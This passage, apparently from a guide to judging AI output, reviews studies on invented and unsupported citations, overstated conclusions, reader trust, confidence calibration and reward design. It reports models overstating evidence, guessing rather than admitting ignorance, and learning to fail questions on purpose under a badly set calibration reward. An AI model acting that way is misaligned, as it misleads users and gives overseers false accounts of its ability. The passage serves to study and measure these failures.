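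Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, dealt with this by checking their program's flags by hand. The program flagged 2,950 papers from three computational linguistics conferences, and they confirmed an invented reference in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. They confirmed one in 5.45% of the papers with a single flagged reference and 61% of those with four.

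Real detectors have false alarm rates far above 1%. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, of which 33 had serious problems. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references. Four of the tools flagged faulty references at about twice the rate of sound ones, and the fifth flagged both at roughly the same rate. A clean result can be more informative than a flag. For example, RefChecker passed 35 of the 71 sound references but only one of the 33 faulty ones, a likelihood ratio of about 16. The test was small, but it suggests using such tools to clear references and checking flagged ones by hand.

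Opening the link does not catch every invented citation either. Nine of the 13 that İlter found combined details from real works. One gave the correct identifying number for Self-Refine, a well-known 2023 paper, but invented the authors and altered the title. A reader can catch this by comparing the citation's title, authors and place of publication with those on the page that opens.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

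Citations in AI output fail the support check more often than the existence or relevance check. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program matched each sentence to its citation and opened the page, and an AI judge decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of cited claims were judged to be supported.

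| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Several features of the method could make the last column too low. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge was unsure, so a failed claim is not necessarily false. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any it was not meant to support. For the relevance check, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or about two printed pages. Onweller and colleagues do not say whether the same limit applied to the fact check. If it did, support further down a long page would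 have counted as missing. They adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but do not report how often it agreed with people.

The exact rate depends heavily on the grading procedure. Rao and colleagues mention a 2025 benchmark in which research agents had a citation accuracy of 78% to 94%, and a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. The gap between relevance and support is harder to attribute to differences in grading, because Onweller and colleagues measured both on the same citations and found a gap of more than 30 percentage points for most models.

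In a second test, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times a model could call its search tools. As the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the pass rate on the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Pass rates for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, with models mixing up facts as the number of sources grows.

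The direction may well be right, but the size of the fall is doubtful. Onweller and colleagues give no sample sizes for this test. GPT-5.4 also passed 48% of checks in the main experiment, where the commercial models typically made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and that is hard to reconcile with 17% at 150 calls. The results also don't show that a short search produces a better report, because a model that makes two calls may attempt fewer difficult claims.

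A legal brief filed in Delaware in January 2026 shows how an error can survive the easier checks. The plaintiffs' lawyers had used a generative AI tool to revise the brief and had not verified the result, according to the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). Their opponents pointed out that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks from false statements of law but kept the statements.

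The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for others, almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle. The lawyers told the court that their authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", but only the first claim was true of *Perconti*. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court later ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to pay $2,500.

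Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find. Anyone can search a decision for a quoted sentence and see within seconds that it isn't there, but to reject a paraphrase they have to read the decision and be sure that nothing in it means the same thing. A reader can avoid this problem by asking the AI system for the exact passage that supports a claim and then searching the source for those words.

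### Whether the source itself deserves belief

Claims supported by their sources are more accurate on average, though a fully supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong. In the ChatGPT conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, an AI judge rated the factual accuracy of claims supported by the citation beside them at an average of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for claims not supported by any page the system had retrieved. The difference is moderate, and claims that no web page supports may also be harder for a judge to assess.

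Support from a cited page is weaker evidence if another language model wrote the page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Of the pages they could read, Pangram classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

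False alarms probably don't explain this result. Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts in a preliminary test, and a small false-alarm rate would barely change a figure as high as 16%. Pangram also missed about 31% of articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, so the true share may be higher.

Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test whether the AI-generated pages were accurate, and many may be. But a page written by one model is weak confirmation of a claim made by another, because both models may have learned the same mistake. Such pages also make it easier to find "support" for a false claim. For an important claim, the reader can look for the study, statute or official record that the page relied on.

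### Whether the conclusion reflects all the evidence

In the drug example, every cited trial may exist and have found what the answer says it found, while the answer's conclusion mentions only the favourable trials. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use "smoothing" to mean a report's turning mixed or narrow evidence into a stronger conclusion than its sources warrant.

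Language models measure overstatement in several steps. The first step extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the documents the report cites for supporting evidence, and a second agent searches the same documents for exceptions, limits and contrary findings. The system groups the evidence by topic, so that supporting and contrary findings on the same point appear together. Finally, a judge scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means material overstatement, and 4 or more means severe overstatement.

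One conclusion that scored 4 was that a family of AI models needs far fewer parameters than its rivals and is less prone to overfitting, which means memorising training examples instead of learning from them. The cited documents reported some efficient models of this kind, but they also showed that such models often have at least as many parameters as their rivals and can overfit badly when data are scarce.

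Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The ranges below run from each system's best set to its worst.

| System | Conclusions materially overstated | Conclusions severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
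| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The absolute shares are less certain than the ranking. Two people independently scored 73 of the conclusions. The AI judge came within one point of the first person's score 93% of the time, but that person agreed with only 62% of the judge's "materially overstated" ratings. The two people gave the same score only 58% of the time, so part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. Noise in the scoring is unlikely to explain differences as large as the one between Sol and Gemini.

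The method also compares a conclusion only with the documents that the report cites, so a report that leaves out every unfavourable study can score well. Amani and colleagues found that 14% to 53% of claims, depending on the platform, rested on search results that the answer never cited. A reference list can therefore differ a good deal from what the system used.

Smoothing may occur partly because the models rarely open the documents they cite. Luna opened only 19% of them, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on short search-engine extracts, which often leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of conclusions that were materially overstated fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing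 only the full text or only the instructions reduced overstatement much less.

A reader can do the same by uploading the documents and asking for the conditions and contrary findings behind each conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when the model was asked which of two approaches is better, perhaps because it drops qualifications to justify a choice.

### What citations do to readers' trust

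Few readers make any of these checks. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues asked 303 people to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*). Some participants saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five. Each citation appeared as a number, such as [1], and showed its web address only when the participant hovered over it. The addresses were relevant search results for some participants, while for others they came at random from earlier participants' questions.

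People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations did not increase trust more than one did. People looked at the address of a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%.

The abstract says that even random citations raised trust, but the paper's text supports this only indirectly. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. The only direct comparison between random citations and no citations covers just the answers whose citations people had checked, and it found no significant difference in trust (7.55 against 7.73).

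The study's design is a better reason to believe the abstract. For nine in ten answers, participants never moved the mouse over a citation. They saw the same bare number whether the source was relevant or random, so a citation could affect their trust in that answer only by being present. The lower average for random citations presumably came from people who looked at one, found it absurd and may have trusted later answers less.

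People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. This doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check its citations.

### Whether training and tools improve only the cheap checks

If readers reward the presence of a citation but rarely open it, developers have good reason to fix the failures that readers notice first. A broken link is obvious, and a program can detect it easily. An unsupported sentence takes minutes to find, and an overstated conclusion may take hours. Training and tools will therefore probably get very good at ensuring that sources exist and are relevant, while unsupported sentences and overstated conclusions persist.

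Commercial models are much better at citing working links and relevant sources than at citing sources that support their claims. Nobody has shown that training caused this gap, and none of these studies trained a model to pass one check and then measured how it did on the others. A simple tool removes most dead links, but Rao and colleagues, who tested it, did not measure whether the repaired links supported the claims.

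The data from Onweller and colleagues show mixed results across successive models. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on links and relevance, but its support score was lower, at 48% compared with 59%, which fits the suspicion. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on all three measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 on all three, with support rising from 52% to 59%.

Serious errors can also be reduced, as overstatement was when models were given full documents and clear instructions. A developer could reward support directly by having an AI judge compare each sentence with its source during training. That would be a better target than working links, but it would also train the model to satisfy the judge, even when the judge is wrong.

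### How much a spot check can show

A reader who can't check every citation in a long report can check a few at random. If a share *p* of the citations fail to support their sentences, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 45% of citations are unsupported, the chance of finding at least one by checking five is 1 − 0.55⁵, or 95%. The 45% rate is close to the median for the 11 commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested. If only 5% are unsupported, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

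| Citations checked | 45% unsupported | 20% unsupported | 5% unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | over 99% | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | over 99% | 99% | 64% |

If five citations are checked and all are supported, that is good evidence against the report being very unreliable. This result is about 15 times as likely if 5% of the citations are unsupported as if 45% are. But it cannot show that a report is nearly free of errors, since a report with one unsupported citation in five will still pass this check about a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one unsupported citation when 5% are unsupported, a reader would need to check 59.

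The calculation assumes the reader picks citations at random and judges them correctly. Checking the first five on the page may miss a weak section further down. Someone about to act on one claim should check that claim first, but checking a citation chosen for its importance reveals little about the failure rate in the rest of the report.

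## Reading stated confidence

A reader without time to open even five sources can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, from 0 to 100. They can treat the number as a probability or use it to decide what to check first, starting with answers rated 60 before those rated 95. A model's numbers can be good for one of these purposes and useless for the other.

### Calibration and separation

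Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are right. But a model that gives every answer at 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers to doubt. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to explain why they report AUROC alongside calibration. When confidence is constant, AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

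The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, often one bin for every ten percentage points. In each bin, they calculate the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. An ECE of 0.10 means stated confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average, though the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

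The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions and get the same 80 right:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
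|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on 80 answers, 76 of them right | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Confidence on 20 answers, 4 of them right | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Models A and C have almost the same Brier score for opposite reasons. C is badly overconfident, but once a reader learns that its "90%" means 20%, its numbers are as informative as B's. A reader can't correct A's numbers this way because they contain no information about individual answers. Someone who keeps records of a model's performance should therefore care most about separation, while someone who takes its stated confidence at face value also needs calibration.

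A model that is right with frequency *p* and always gives *p* as its confidence has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for Model A. The score can be lower only if the model's confidence is higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Why the number is cheap talk

Developers commonly train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.6 whether the model adds "60% sure", "99% sure" or nothing. This reward therefore doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

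Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while declining to guess earns zero. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

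A model that always guesses scores higher than one that knows the same things but admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with invented details. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

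They propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9. (At 0.75 the cost is 3, although the 2025 paper prints 2.)

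A short proof shows that, under ordinary grading, guessing scores better on average than not answering, and this conclusion is hard to dispute. The proof doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in real models comes from this incentive. Experiments that change only the reward during training are better evidence on that question.

### A reward that makes honesty pay

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the point for a correct answer but subtract the squared error in the stated confidence. If the model states confidence *q*, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². With a true chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

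*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true chance. If that chance is 0.6, the model scores 0.36 on average by stating 0.6, but only 0.36 − 0.35², or 0.2375, by stating 0.95. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the probability one actually believes gives the best expected score. Under this rule, the penalty for overclaiming depends on whether the answer is right, and an honest signal needs that difference in penalty.

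The size of the penalty matters, though. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a badly designed reward can encourage a model to fail on purpose. Suppose a developer doubles the penalty to put more weight on calibration. An honest attempt at a question with a 0.3 chance of success now earns an average reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns exactly 0, so the model does better by not trying. With the single penalty, the honest attempt earns an average of 0.3², or 0.09, so the model does better by trying.

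If the developer multiplies the penalty by *k*, an honest attempt scores *p*[1 − *k*(1 − *p*)], which is negative whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*. Doubling the penalty makes deliberate failure score better than an honest attempt whenever the model has less than an even chance of being correct, but a multiplier of 1 or less never does. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has no safe multiplier because its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. Under that rule, with a multiplier of 1, an honest attempt at *p* = 0.3 scores about −0.31.

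Tan and colleagues report that models learned to fail selectively on practical datasets under the unsafe rewards, and that the safe rewards were resistant to this. A model that fails on purpose and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated on those questions, so a calibration figure is of little use without the accuracy figure.

They also show that the schemes of Kalai and Damani are closely related. Suppose the threshold *t* in Kalai's exam is drawn at random with probability density 2(1 − *t*), so that low thresholds are more likely than high ones. The model gives an answer and one number *q*, and it counts as answering whenever the threshold is below *q*. The average score is then 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is exactly Damani's reward.

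### What the new reward achieved

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the trained models on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics.

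| | Trained on correctness only | Trained on correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar tasks: ECE | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar tasks: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would get exactly these figures, so the trained model's stated confidence had become useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

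The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, but lowered accuracy by about one point. It did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.69 corresponds, for example, to splitting the answers into a more confident group that is 78% right and a less confident group that is 42% right. That helps in deciding what to check first, but 22% of the answers in the confident group are still wrong. On unfamiliar tasks, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

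Some of the missing information was already in the model trained on correctness alone. Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities that this model gave to the words of its answer as it wrote them. On HotpotQA, this average had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than that of the retrained model's stated confidence, but its ECE was poor, at 0.36. The advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tasks, where the AUROC fell to 0.60.

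In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward, written in a different form, on factual questions. The ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05, while accuracy barely moved from about 35%. The Brier score fell from 0.50 to 0.17. A model with 35% accuracy that always stated 35% confidence would score 0.23, so the training both lowered the stated confidence and made it better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

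*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reran Damani's method as a baseline for its own and got a less favourable result. The same 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects. Compared with ordinary training, the ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.20, about as much as in Damani's experiment, but the AUROC was only 0.54 and accuracy dropped from 47.6% to 46.0%. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, did better on the same test, with an AUROC of 0.66 and higher accuracy than after ordinary training. Researchers have some reason to present a rival method unflatteringly, but the difference between the two models suggests that the outcome does vary. Calibration seems to carry over partly to new subjects, and separation less dependably.

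### Why the same few numbers keep appearing

Many models use only a small part of the confidence scale. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three small open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the confidence scores clustered on a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

They then trained one of the three, Qwen3-8B, with Damani's reward. The ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted among the few confidence values it used most until its average confidence was about right, but it had not learned to give wrong answers lower values. On a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

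This happens because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, and its push towards a number is proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model states "30%" once in a thousand answers and "90%" once in ten, the same advantage in reward pushes it towards "30%" a hundred times less strongly than towards "90%". A model that almost never expresses doubt therefore gets very little practice at it.

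Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add a training stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own outcome. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a correct answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. They then train the model on equal numbers of answers for every target. In their tests, this improved both calibration and separation with five training methods.

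In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same bunching on code and mathematics, even after calibration training. They propose abandoning the written number. Their model ends each answer with a slot for one of two reserved symbols, and the relative probability of the two serves as its confidence score. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, and in their tests scores spread across the whole range. Users could see the score only if the supplier chose to show it.

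When a model's stated confidences bunch together, the meaning of a number depends on how often the model gives it. If a model gives 95% for nearly every answer, "95%" has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but an occasional "70%" may be a serious warning.

### How well current models know what they know

Independent tests show large differences between recent frontier models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions, each asked three times. The models searched the folder, answered and stated a confidence from 0 to 100.

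When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, so readers couldn't use low confidence to spot the wrong ones. Its confidence averaged 98.5, while 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers a confidence in that range. Its confidence in those 97 averaged 94.5, and 95% of them were right. It gave a confidence below 90 to 8 of its 13 wrong answers and 18 of its 110 right ones, so wrong answers were nearly four times as likely as right ones to fall below 90.

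This is a small test by one author, and its 123 results are not independent because they come from asking each question three times. The grading program also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, which makes the models look more overconfident than they are. Across all six models with the full folder, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80. A provisional regrading reduced that to about 50%, so the exact share of confident errors is uncertain.

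Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model estimated its chance for each one, then spent up to three weeks on the whole set. After the researchers removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model solved nine of them, with computer-checked proofs.

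| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model gave its answers an average 62% chance of being correct but solved only 10% of the conjectures, for an ECE of 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Its ratings still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. Taking the ratings literally would have badly misled a mathematician, but using them to choose which problems to try first would have saved time.

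Nine successes are too few for precise figures. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, and the true AUROC could be from about 0.5 to 0.9 by the usual approximation. Some of the solved conjectures were also related, so a single idea settled more than one. The model was also predicting whether it would find a proof, which is harder than judging an answer it has already written.

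Models do much better on short questions with a fixed set of options. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 private questions with four options each. Some require calculation or spatial reasoning, some ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and some are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

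One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, nearly matching the best models despite answering fewer questions correctly (70.5%, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Always stating one's own average accuracy would score 0.21 for the volunteer and 0.14 for Gemini, so the volunteer gained more by varying confidence from question to question. However, the unknowable questions make it unusually easy to separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones, because 25% is obviously the right confidence to state for them.

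More reasoning before answering helped somewhat. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low setting to about 0.12 at its two higher ones. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same generation, so a cheaper version of a model may not be as well calibrated as the expensive one.

### Declining to answer

A model can also show doubt by not answering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining. This is Kalai's scheme with a threshold of 0.5, and scores range from −100 to 100.

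Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, so the net score implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. When it answers, it is right about 87% of the time.

The improvement seems to come from greater knowledge rather than from declining to answer more often. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right with a net score of 43, which implies 24% wrong. Both models gave a full answer to about 91% of the questions, though the comparison is rough because the question sets differ. When Fable 5.2 doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

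Other developers have made a different choice. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, give a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions they fail to get right. If such a model knew the answers to half the questions, it would get only 2% wrong, and about 96% of the answers it gave would be right, so the fact that it answered would be strong evidence that the answer was correct. But the 4% figure doesn't measure how much the model knows. A very small model, with under two billion parameters, comes third on this measure with 8%, presumably because it declines most questions.

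### Hedges in words

Most chatbot users never ask for a numerical confidence estimate, and instead see phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". A hedge is a useful signal only if the model uses it selectively. A warning that appears under every medical answer, however sensible, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. Preference training also discourages hedges, because raters like assured answers.

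Guo and colleagues tested whether a model can be trained to give verbal warnings selectively. They taught it to write a marker containing the word "uncertain" wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. An answer with chance *p* of being right therefore scores 7*p* − 2 on average without the marker and 3.5*p* with it, so including the marker raises the expected score when *p* is below about 57%.

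The share of wrong answers containing the marker rose from 38% to 59%, averaged over six sets of factual questions. Guo and colleagues also built a system that used the marker and a check on the model's internal state to decide when to search for more information. The system caught 88% of the wrong answers on their development questions after training, up from 15% before.

About 83% of the answers this system flagged were wrong, but the trained model got only 29% of the questions right across the six sets. If the development questions were similarly hard, about seven in ten answers picked at random would also have been wrong. The experiment shows that training can make a verbal warning much more common in wrong answers. It doesn't show that "probably" is more common in an ordinary chatbot's wrong answers, since the chatbot wasn't rewarded for using the word that way.

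When an AI hedges, a reader can ask which claim the hedge applies to and request a probability that the claim is true. Stating confidence as a number doesn't make it more honest, but the reader can record the number and compare it with what turns out to be true.

### Correcting the numbers on one's own questions

Published figures come from particular models and questions, so anyone who relies on a model regularly should measure how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy on their own work, which takes only a spreadsheet.

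1. Collect questions of the kind one really asks, whose answers one can establish independently. Include hard ones, because a test without wrong answers can't measure separation.
2. Ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer, in the same words each time, and write it down before checking.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong by a rule fixed in advance.
4. Divide the answers into two or three groups according to the numbers that the model actually uses, and work out the share of right answers in each.
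5. From then on, replace the stated number with the share for its group. If the groups have about the same share, ignore the number.

Here is how the result might look after 200 answers, with invented figures:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 140 | 119 | 85% | 78–90% |
| 80–94 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 45–74% |
| Below 80 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22–61% |

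This user should read "97%" as about 85% and check any answer below 95% before acting on it. They can't yet say whether answers in the lowest group are worse than those in the middle group, because the two intervals overlap so much.

The sample must be large enough to put enough answers in each confidence group. If about 80% of a group's answers are right, it takes about 60 answers to estimate that share to within ten percentage points, and about 250 to get within five. A model that states less than 90% confidence on one answer in five would have to answer 300 questions to produce 60 such answers. Asking the same question several times doesn't help much, since the results aren't independent.

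Estimating a single correction for the whole scale takes fewer answers. The standard method, temperature scaling, pulls all the numbers towards the middle by the same rule. For a right-or-wrong outcome, it converts each confidence to odds and raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. With *T* = 2, a stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) compares stated confidence with accuracy for Jev, a model that sorted customers' messages into 77 categories. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when it gave a confidence of 1.0, but 44% of the time when it gave one between 0.6 and 0.7. Rescaling its confidence with a temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages reduced the calibration error by a third. This is one small firm's test of one narrow task, so 50 messages is better treated as a minimum for a first correction than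 as a general rule.

Temperature scaling also can't move a number from above 50% to below it, so it could not have corrected the forecasts about the conjectures, where a stated 60% meant roughly 5%. Grouping can handle such cases if there are enough answers. Either correction needs to be tested on answers that weren't used to fit it, and each kind of question needs its own table. Damani's model was off by 3 points on the questions it had trained for and by 21 on the others, and a correction fitted on tax questions may fail just as badly on medical ones.

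## Reading the reasoning an AI shows

A record of past accuracy can show which group of answers to doubt, but not what is wrong with a particular answer. Many AI systems display reasoning with an answer, and a reader can search it for the mistake.

People often confuse two important properties of the reasoning an AI shows. Faithfulness is whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Error verifiability is how well the reasoning lets a reader tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

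### A solution with one wrong step

Suppose a clinic orders 14 boxes of 24 vaccine doses, uses 34 doses a day for six days and then throws away a quarter of what is left. An AI system says that 114 doses remain and shows five steps:

| Step | Line as written | Rechecked alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Doses ordered | 14 × 24 = 336 | Correct |
| 2. Doses used | 34 × 6 = 184 | Wrong: it is 204 |
| 3. Doses left | 336 − 184 = 152 | Correct subtraction |
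| 4. Doses thrown away | 152 ÷ 4 = 38 | Correct division |
| 5. Doses remaining | 152 − 38 = 114 | Correct subtraction |

The right answer is 99. Someone who saw only "114" would have to solve the whole problem to learn that it is wrong. With the steps, they can check each one separately on a calculator and find that only step 2 fails. Steps 3 to 5 pass even though they carry the wrong number forward, so a reader who checks only the last few steps will miss the error.

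Readers can catch some errors only by comparing the steps with the question. If the solution had calculated the discarded quarter from the whole order, it would have subtracted 84 from 132 and reached 48, with every calculation correct. A missing step is even harder to notice.

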